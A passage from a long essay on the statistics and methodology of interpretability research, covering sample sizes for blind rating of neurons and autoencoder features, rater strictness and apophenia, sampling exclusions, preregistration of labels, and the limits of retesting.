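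The gap shrank from 25 points to 9, but the margin of error on that 16-point change is about 19 points, so there may be nothing to explain. If the change is real, Elhage and colleagues suggest a plausible reason, which is that larger models may have more sophisticated neurons that take longer than two minutes to understand. The team also tested a 16-layer model with an extra normalising step but no SoLU. Its score was about halfway between those of the other two models of that size, and with 60 neurons it can't be distinguished from either.

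To get the margin down to 5 points, a study needs

$$n = p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2,$$

which is about 350 neurons for a share of 35% and 385 in the worst case, a share of 50%. Measuring the gap between 35% and 60% that precisely takes about 720 neurons from each model. Halving the margin always takes four times as many neurons, but the size of the model hardly matters: 350 neurons are about as informative about a layer of 4,000 as about a model with millions.

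At two minutes each, 350 neurons would take one person less than 12 hours. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a real 9-point gap would need about 450 neurons per model, or 30 hours of reading in total. That is a modest amount of work to settle whether SoLU helps the largest model.

Rating new units is usually a better use of those hours than rereading old ones. Suppose a study has time for 600 readings and the true share is 50%. Reading 600 units once gives a margin of error of 4 points. Reading 60 units ten times gives a margin of almost 13 points, even if the repeats remove every rating error. Colin and colleagues came to the same conclusion from a pilot with 80 features, so they tested more features with fewer repeats. The user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* started with 21 participants but covered only two features, so it couldn't have estimated a share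 with any number of participants.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) is an example of better sampling. The researchers drew five separate samples of 100 neurons and reported 95% confidence intervals. But their rater was a language model, and it used only the top 20 images for each neuron.

### A strict rater and a generous one

These margins cover only chance variation in which neurons were sampled. One of the three SoLU raters passed about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40%. If they had divided the 300 ordinary neurons equally, that difference would be about twice what chance could easily produce. After revealing which neurons came from which model, the team found that the stricter rater had been less willing to overlook weak activations.

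All three passed about 60% of the SoLU neurons, so the gap was 40 points for one rater and 20 for the others. Blinding makes each rater apply the same standard to both models, but the size of the gap still depends on the standard. With $f$ and $h$ again standing for the shares of meaningless and meaningful units that a rater passes,

$$\text{observed gap} = (h - f) \times \text{true gap}.$$

If the raters recognised 95% of the meaningful neurons, the observed 35% and 60% would correspond to very different true shares:

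| Meaningless neurons passed by mistake | True share, ordinary model | True share, SoLU model | True gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 63% | 26 |
| 10% | 29% | 59% | 29 |
| 33% | 3% | 44% | 40 |

The last row uses the rate at which a single reader in the BERT study found patterns in random sentences. The 80% rule was probably stricter than a single reader's judgment, but the SoLU study included no random sets, so it can't show which row is closest to the truth. In every row, the SoLU model has the larger share of neurons that look readable. The study is therefore much better evidence for that ranking than for any particular share.

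A rater who saw a pattern in everything would pass every neuron from both models, even if researchers sampled the neurons at random and hid which model each came from. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used language models to judge 25 features from each of three autoencoder designs, without telling them which design a feature came from. The judges could answer "no clear concept", but they named a concept for 100%, 96% and 84% of the features from the three designs. Nearly all the features may have had clear themes, but the test included no sets of unrelated texts, so there is no way to know how often the judges would have named a concept for those too.

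### Clean at the top

The correction above assumes that raters make mistakes equally often on both models, but SoLU gives a reason to doubt this. SoLU alone made the models perform noticeably worse, so Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a normalising step that rescales the layer's output. SoLU shrinks a concept that is spread over many neurons, but the normalising step can enlarge it again when nothing stronger is present. The model can therefore still use concepts that barely activate any single neuron.

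One team member checked the effect of the normalising step on a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. He sorted around a thousand examples from before and after the step. Unrelated examples were much more common after it, particularly where the neuron was weakly active. He knew which examples came from before the step and which from after, and the team warns that this could have biased the result, though they think the effect was too striking to be an illusion.

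The blind raters saw only strong activations. They could have judged every neuron correctly and still overestimated how much SoLU had helped, because it may have made the strongest activations easier to interpret while moving the mixed meanings elsewhere. In the note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues write that they had hoped a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall. Later experiments made them doubt this, especially in models deliberately designed so that strong activations have one meaning.

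*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that an ordinary neuron's wider range of activations often forms several clusters, each of which makes sense on its own. So the weaker activations that a top-20 list leaves out may reflect the neuron's other meanings rather than noise.

### Rating the whole range

Bricken and colleagues changed the protocol to address this weakness in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features. Team member Adam Jermyn rated a random set of units without knowing which were neurons and which were features. The team divided each unit's activations into 11 equal bands between zero and the maximum, and sampled from every band. Jermyn formed one hypothesis about each unit from all the samples, then scored individual bands against it.

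The score had five parts:

- confidence in the interpretation (0–3)
- how well the strongly activating tokens fit it (0–5)
- how well it fits the tokens that the unit makes the model more likely to predict next (0–3)
- a bonus point if the predicted tokens that don't fit have clearly smaller effects than those that do (0–1)
- how specific the interpretation is (0–3)

The maximum is 14, because a unit with full marks for its predicted tokens has no misfits and can't earn the bonus.

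Jermyn scored 412 bands from 162 units. The median feature scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Stronger bands fitted the hypotheses better than weaker ones, so the features didn't fit perfectly either.

This is strong evidence that the features were easier to read than the neurons in that small model, though the sample is smaller than 412 makes it sound. Bands from the same unit share a hypothesis, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. With $m$ bands per unit and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the number of independent observations is roughly

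$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Each unit had about 2.5 bands, so if scores from the same unit had a correlation of 0.8, the 412 scores would be equivalent to about 184 independent ones, divided between neurons and features. The median of 12 also can't be compared directly with SoLU's 60%, because a median doesn't give the share of features that pass a given standard.

The predicted tokens provide some protection against apophenia, because it is harder to imagine a theme that fits both a set of texts and the words the unit promotes than one that fits the texts alone. When Bricken and colleagues rated features from their random-weights control, some scored about zero. The rest scored higher, but still below the trained model's features, partly because their predicted tokens made no sense. The automatic score for predicting activations ranked the random model above the trained one because the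 random model had many single-token features. The protection is only partial, because the rater sees the predicted tokens before settling on an interpretation and can adjust it to fit them.

### Blind ratings since then

Other groups soon used blind rating to compare autoencoder designs. For *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five people rated 150 random features from one language model and seven people rated 192 from another. The researchers didn't tell raters which autoencoder, layer or part of the model each feature came from. Because of a debugging problem, raters saw one group of features separately and knew which part of the model these came from. This shouldn't have affected the comparison between designs, since the group included features from both designs.

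In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters scored features from 81 autoencoders, using examples from each feature's whole activation range, and rated three autoencoder designs about equally. The designs may still differ in readability. If each rater scored one feature per autoencoder, the study covered 135 features per design and could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

Researchers now often use blind ratings by people to check an automatic method. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators judged a system's interpretations of 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers. One annotator agreed with the system about whether an interpretation was plausible for 38 features, and the other for 37. They agreed only 70% of the time when choosing among three options for how a feature's inputs relate to its effect on the output. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for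 chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.576. The researchers chose the 40 features to include low, middle and high scores, which is sensible for testing a score, but the sample can't show what share of all features are readable.

A better way to deal with imagined patterns is to give raters a task with a right answer. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tried to pick out the one text in five that didn't activate a feature. The other four came from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and the rater didn't know which tenth. Across 105 features, they were right 64% of the time, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. Guessing would give 20%. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

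A rater who can find a theme in any five texts gains nothing from it in this test unless the theme excludes the odd text. Ratings can also be checked against each other: Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared two raters on the same 40 features and report a correlation of 0.87. But the true chance level may be above 20%, because the highlighting in the odd text falls on random tokens, which could sometimes give it away. The test also can't show that the theme is specific to the feature, since the four similar texts might activate many other directions too.

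Raters' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In the study by Colin and colleagues, which compared six models, people were most confident when describing features from the image model DINOv2. But they were worst at pointing to where DINOv2's features would be active in a new image, and their descriptions of those features agreed least with each other.

Blindly rating a random sample of a unit's activating texts can't show whether the unit fails to activate on other texts that fit the theme. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling a feature's activating examples, then checked whether the feature activated on them. Of 1,347 features with excellent automatic scores, only 82 (6%) activated on no more than half of the new texts, but no list of activating texts would have exposed them.

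The new texts might have been bad imitations, so annotators compared 62 that had failed to activate their intended feature with real examples of that feature. The researchers mixed in 24 real examples and 16 texts written for other features, without telling the annotators which were which. The annotators judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples mixed in. They rated all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related. These controls show that the annotators weren't seeing resemblances everywhere, which the SoLU study couldn't show about its raters.

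### What the sample leaves out

A random sample represents only the pool it was drawn from. *ScopeSAE* (2026) bases its interpretability scores on 100 features drawn "uniformly at random" from those that had already passed filters for interpretability. The average score therefore describes only features that passed, and two methods could get the same score even if the filters had removed far more features from one than from the other.

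Bricken and colleagues left out 168 features that were never active and 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million examples, together 11% of the autoencoder's features. They believe the very rare ones are an artefact of training, and almost none of them seemed interpretable. That is a good reason to exclude them from a study of what the language model represents, but a weaker one for excluding them when judging the autoencoder, because producing useless features is one of its faults.

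Excluding some features before sampling can change the result a lot. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda reports that six of the first eight features he looked at seemed interpretable, after excluding very rare ones. But the rare ones made up more than half of his autoencoder. If none of those were interpretable and 75% of the rest were, less than 38% of all the features would be interpretable. With only eight features examined, the true share among the rest could be anywhere from 35% to 97%. Nanda says he didn't study this rigorously.

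Filters can remove even more of a sample. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a very wide autoencoder, then dropped those that were too rare or didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples, which left 2,061. They acknowledge that the filtering may favour simpler features, and they report how many they dropped, so readers can see that the results describe about a fifth of the sample.

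Counting every live unit equally has a drawback, because some units affect the model's output far more than others. If the important units are easier to interpret, interpretable units can be a small minority of the layer and still account for much of its effect on the output. Researchers should therefore specify whether they are reporting the share of units or the share of that effect.

In real networks, a small share of features can account for most of the activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that transcoder features that closely match a single neuron make up 5.9% of the features but 57.9% of the activations in the late layers of a Gemma model with one billion parameters.

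Important features may also be easier to interpret. Crowdworkers in *Sparse Feature Circuits* rated the interpretability of random features at 52.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 62.3 for the 30 features that mattered most for a grammar task and 81.5 for the 30 that mattered most for a task using short biographies. Weighting by importance could miss unexpected faults, though, because a unit that matters only in a rare emergency would get almost no weight.

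### When the raters are the researchers

Team members did the rating for *Softmax Linear Units*, *Towards Monosemanticity* and the odd-one-out test. Expertise helps with hard units. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responds to some strings in base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. At first the feature seemed to follow no rule, but the researchers eventually realised that the strings it responds to decode to ordinary text. A crowdworker with two minutes to rate that feature would almost certainly have marked it as unreadable.

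Blinding keeps researchers from favouring their new design over the old one, but they may also want units in general to be readable, and blinding does not correct for that. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two team members together inspected 30 random live features from each autoencoder. To call a feature readable, they required a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and in weaker ones too, and they still expected mistakes in both directions. Because they worked together, one could easily have influenced the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate verdicts would have been.

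Outside raters have less at stake, but they aren't neutral either. *Sparse Feature Circuits* acknowledges that the choice of annotators affected its ratings. A reasonable compromise is for researchers to rate all the units separately and for outsiders to rate some of the same ones, with random sets hidden among them. If the researchers pass many more real units than the outsiders but no more random sets, expertise probably explains the difference. If they also pass more random sets, they are probably being too generous.

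## What writing the label and the test down in advance can establish

A rater who reads a random sample blind can still widen a neuron's label from "sailing" to "water" when a canoe trip turns up, then count the canoe trip as a success. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by having the researcher record the hypothesis, the test and the rule for judging the result before seeing the test data. Medicine, economics and experimental psychology have widely adopted preregistration over the past decade, but it is still rare in interpretability.

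Labels are hard to preregister because researchers need to read some examples before they can propose one. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) handle a similar problem in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* by asking for two records. Before training a model, the researcher writes down the question, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods the model has to beat. After finishing the model but before testing it, the researcher adds its details and declares any changes to the plan. For a neuron, the researcher can record everything except the label first, then add the label before testing it.

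### One neuron, step by step

For neuron 1402, the imaginary "sailing" neuron, the procedure could go like this.

1. The researcher records how the draw will work and a random seed, the number that lets anyone repeat it. This prevents the researcher from picking a neuron that looks clean. The seed should come from outside, such as next week's lottery numbers. If 6% of neurons look clean, someone free to choose the seed would find one after about 17 tries.
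2. The researcher splits the texts into two halves at random, keeping passages from the same document together, and reads examples from one half only. This keeps the examples that suggested the label out of the test.
3. The researcher lodges the label with a registry that adds a timestamp. The entry says what fits ("travel by sail; canoes don't count") and names a rival label, such as "boats". This prevents the canoe trip from becoming a success later.
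4. The same entry fixes the test and the pass mark. The researcher will take 200 sailing texts from the unopened half, chosen without checking the neuron, and 200 texts that activate it, drawn from its whole range. The label passes if at least 70% of the sailing texts push the neuron above a stated activation, and a blind rater finds that at least 70% of the activating texts are about sailing. This prevents the researcher from choosing a lenient score after seeing the results.
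5. The researcher opens the other half, runs the test once and reports the result. The sailing texts guard against a label that is too broad.

The rival label matters because "sailing" could pass a test that "boats" would pass equally well. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis that must be distinguished from alternatives. One test it covers is whether the same description also fits unrelated features.

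The entry should also allow for an unclear result. With 200 texts, a score of 68% has a margin of error of about six points, so the true figure could be above or below 70%. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) proposes registering a budget along with the claim, as clinical trials do, after a pilot has shown roughly how much testing the claim will need. Its results suggest some claims will remain undecided anyway, because halving the share of undecided claims takes four times the budget.

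Now suppose that only 60 of the 200 sailing texts activate the neuron, so the label "sailing" fails at 30%. The researcher might look for a narrower label that would have passed by sorting the texts into 20 topics of ten texts each, such as regattas, knots and naval history. Even if the topic makes no difference to the neuron, there is a 62% chance that at least one topic will reach 60%, twice the true rate. A researcher who hadn't recorded the original label and test could then publish a "regatta neuron" and never mention sailing. A record made in advance preserves the failure of "sailing" and shows that "regattas" is a new hypothesis, which needs to be tested on new texts.

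Passing the test would support one label for one neuron. To make a claim about prevalence, the researcher would draw a few hundred neurons with the same seed.

### Image neurons tested on new photographs

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues ran much of this procedure, without preregistering it, in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023). They trained an image network to recognise ten kinds of scene and studied a layer of 64 neurons, 14 of which never activated. For each of the other 50, a program compared the images that activated the neuron strongly with those that barely activated it, and proposed a label from about two million Wikipedia categories. The researchers then searched Google Images for each label and ran the network on the photographs they found.

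All 50 labels had scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on the original images, but only 20 passed on the new ones. "Fire hydrant" had scored 0.99, yet its neuron activated on only 6% of the new fire hydrant images, compared with 13% of the other images. The original score was probably so high because it counted every non-activating image without a fire hydrant as correct, and most images contain no fire hydrant. This is a good reason to test labels on new data, whether or not the labels were timestamped beforehand.

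Dalal and colleagues set a weak criterion, though. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its matching images activated the neuron, however often other images did. Every label would have passed for a neuron that activated on every image. They then used images they had set aside to test whether those matching a confirmed label activated the neuron more strongly than others.

| Neuron | Label | Matching images that activate it | Other images that activate it | p-value |
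|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | building | 81% | 73% | 0.0995 |
| 0 | building, dome | 90% | 78% | 0.0023 |
| 1 | crosswalk | 91% | 29% | below 0.00001 |

"Building, dome" passes both tests but is a poor label. If one photograph in ten showed a domed building, knowing that neuron 0 activated on a photograph would raise the chance that it showed one from 10% to about 11%. The gap between the two groups gives an informedness of 0.12. Gale and colleagues refused to call AlexNet's butterfly unit a butterfly detector even though its informedness was 0.82.

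The comparison slightly understates how well the label fits, because some of the other images came from searches such as "skyscraper" and also show buildings. But even if every skyscraper image activated the neuron, about 70% of the remaining images must have activated it too.

The p-value is small because the difference is probably real and the test used more than 700 images. But working back from the test statistic, a domed building would activate neuron 0 more strongly than another image only about 61% of the time, when a useless label would give 50%. Of the 20 confirmed labels, 19 had p-values below 0.05. If the pass mark had also required a gap of 50 percentage points between matching and other images, only five would have passed. (That bar is itself chosen after the fact, so it is only an illustration.)

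### What counted as activating

Dalal and colleagues set the threshold for activating a neuron at 80% of its highest activation on the original images, but their published figures are inconsistent with this. The crosswalk neuron's highest activation was 10.90, so the threshold would be 8.72. They report that 43 of 47 new crosswalk images reached the threshold, yet the median activation across all 47 was 4.13. If 43 had reached 8.72, the median would have been at least 8.72.

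The real threshold was probably much lower, and any activation above zero may have counted as a pass. For each of the 20 confirmed neurons, the median activation on other images is zero if fewer than half of those images pass and positive if more than half do, which is exactly the pattern a threshold of zero would produce. In that case, the result for "building, dome" means only that the neuron did not activate at all on 10% of the matching images and 22% of the others. If the researchers had registered the test code in advance, readers could have seen which threshold they used.

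Neuron 0 is also an example of renaming, since the program's first choice was "building" and its second was "building, dome". For neuron 62, the first two choices were both "sideboard", and only about a fifth of the matching images activated the neuron. The third choice, "buffet", passed. A buffet can be a sideboard, but an image search for the word may well return tables of food, so the pass doesn't clearly support the furniture label.

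Dalal and colleagues report these extra rounds in an appendix and say that combining the labels needs further work. But the rounds make the p-values hard to interpret. The label "building, dome" passes if the Bonferroni correction counts only the two labels tried on neuron 0, which sets the threshold at 0.025, but fails if it counts all 47 confirmed labels tested over three rounds, which lowers the threshold to about 0.001. Either count is defensible, so researchers should choose one before seeing the results.

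### Preregistrations so far

No preregistered study of people labelling neurons seems to exist. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* says that an ethics board approved its user study but doesn't mention preregistration, although the study's rule for dropping vague answers is the kind of rule that should be set in advance. The researchers did publish the responses.

An informal precedent comes from the alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, whose team studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. Team members recorded their predictions throughout, to guard against hindsight bias, and TurnTrout invited readers to record theirs before seeing the results. One question was whether the network had "a substantial number of trivially-interpretable convolutional channels" after its first block. That is a prevalence claim, but a prediction about it is hard to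 score without a definition of "substantial" or "trivially".

The most detailed formal example is the 2026 study in which Chen showed that automatic scores can be high without the label. It lists the decision rules, verdicts, departures from the plan and unplanned analyses, and uses a dagger to mark those chosen after seeing the data. Chen also decided in advance how to describe some possible outcomes, including unwelcome ones. One version of the scoring model did worse than GPT-4 at ranking activations, and Chen had already written the wording for that result.

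Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, turns the idea into a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. A researcher derives a prediction from a proposed mechanism and registers it before the test data exist, alters the mechanism inside the network, and then checks whether the claim still holds under new conditions. Bugaud tried the procedure on a mechanism in a simple type of recurrent network, using 300 newly trained models. At the preregistered setting, 97.8% of the positive predictions were right, and they identified 92.0% of the true cases. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed their preregistered thresholds. Readers who saw only the two that passed would have greatly overestimated how often such hypotheses hold up.

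In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) studied rules that small language models learn and then lose during training, such as using "she" after a girl's name. Of their 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed, and 8 couldn't be scored because a measurement or an intervention had failed its checks.

Two of the failures concerned Li and Sreedhar's theory that a rule survives if the training text contains enough evidence for it relative to a competing pattern. They predicted that rules with a higher ratio of evidence would have higher accuracy, and that the two gender rules, which had collapsed, would have the lowest ratios, but neither prediction held. They then found that their counting program had missed every girl's name in the web text. A simpler count did give the gender rules the lowest ratios, but they didn't claim this as a success. They left the revised theory to be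 tested on models they had trained but never examined. Researchers who rename a neuron after a failed test could likewise leave the new label to be tested on data they haven't examined.

### Leaving room for exploration

Researchers can wait to preregister until they have a label to test. Olah and Jermyn would probably object that discoveries can't be planned, and nobody could have preregistered a search for high-low frequency detectors, because nobody knew that such neurons existed. But Olah's team could have browsed freely, written down a label, and then registered a test on new images.

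Lin and Liu propose a lighter requirement that also suits exploratory work. For each core assumption, authors would provide a test, an analysis of how the conclusions change if the assumption is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it. For the "sailing" neuron, the statement might be "we would give up this label if the neuron stayed inactive on most sailing texts". Such a statement makes a claim easier for others to challenge, but authors can write it after seeing their results, so it does little to stop renaming.

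### A bad test, recorded in advance

Preregistration stops a researcher from changing the test, but it doesn't make the test a good one. If Dalal and colleagues had preregistered their 80% rule word for word, the label "building, dome" would still have passed.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds for explaining a tiny language model that checks brackets, and argues that a claim that misses one "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". One threshold required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of replacing a component's activity with its average. The planned prediction method gave correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five trained copies of the model. McCann switched to another method and got correlations above 0.9995, but the new prediction is mathematically identical to the measurement, so within one model it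 could hardly fail.

McCann says this and adds that two of the other bars were also trivial within a single model. The only real test there was whether the explanation reproduced the model's behaviour, and it failed, with an error 1.74 times the limit. All the bars could fail when McCann applied one copy's explanation to the other copies, and they all did. The numerical bars made the failures easy to see, but anyone who heard only that three of four preregistered bars had passed would have been badly misled.

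Using a preregistered rule, Chen found no evidence that a flaw in the test examples changed the ranking of features. Chen later planted a similar flaw in half of the features, and the rule never detected harm in 200 trials. The planted flaw barely changed the ranking, so there may have been nothing to detect, but nobody yet knows whether the rule would detect real harm.

A researcher can check a test before registering it by trying it on labels that should fail. Running Dalal and colleagues' rule with labels shuffled between neurons would quickly have shown that a neuron active on most images passes with almost any label.

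### What a timestamp proves

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of groups of language models, calls a prediction preregistered if the researchers wrote it to a file before collecting the data. They stored the file's timestamp and its hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, in the project's own repository. The paper describes these as "local records, not a third-party registry". Someone who controls both the file and the hash can replace both, and programmers can put any date on their own saved changes. Chen's preregistration file is due out with the code, and until then readers have to take its dates on trust.

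An outside registry such as OSF or AsPredicted records when a plan was registered, but it lets researchers choose when to make the plan public. Someone working alone could register ten labels for one neuron and reveal only the one that passed. They could also run the test before registering the plan. Testing first is a bigger problem in research on neurons than in medicine, where nobody can know how patients will respond before treating them. A researcher with a neural network on their computer can sometimes test a label in minutes.

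Most breaches are probably less deliberate. Hofman and colleagues tried their two-record form on six doctoral students in machine learning, then asked what each would do if the final test went worse than expected. Three described steps that involved going back to the test data, and two of those thought they could keep updating the preregistration.

The best protection is a test that nobody could have run earlier. Bugaud's rule of registering before the test data exist achieves this if the registration date is reliable. For a text neuron, the researcher could record the label in a public registry and test it on news articles published the following month. Asking a colleague to choose the articles and run the test would also help.

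### Testing again instead

There is a strong argument that a single published label doesn't need preregistration, because new text is so easy to get. A drug company can't easily repeat a trial that took five years, but anyone with access to the model can test the label "sailing" on another thousand texts in an afternoon. An independent test on new texts is better evidence than the original researcher's timestamp, and it works for labels that nobody preregistered.

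However, researchers can easily repeat a quick test until it passes, and new data doesn't settle which measure to use. In an example from Hofman and colleagues, a model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least ten reposts can be nearly 100% accurate, because very few posts do. When the model predicts the number of reposts instead, it explains only about 35% of the variation. Testing on new posts would give much the same two figures, and a researcher could still report the more flattering one. Testing on new texts from the same corpus can also repeat an old mistake, as it would for the BERT neuron whose top Wikipedia sentences begin with dates.

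Retesting is least useful for prevalence claims. Someone who retests every label in a paper can find out which ones hold up, but not how many neurons the researchers tried and left out. For that, the researchers need to record how they chose the neurons and report every failure. Dalal and colleagues list all 50 labels, including the 30 that failed, so readers can see that only 40% passed, even on a lenient test.
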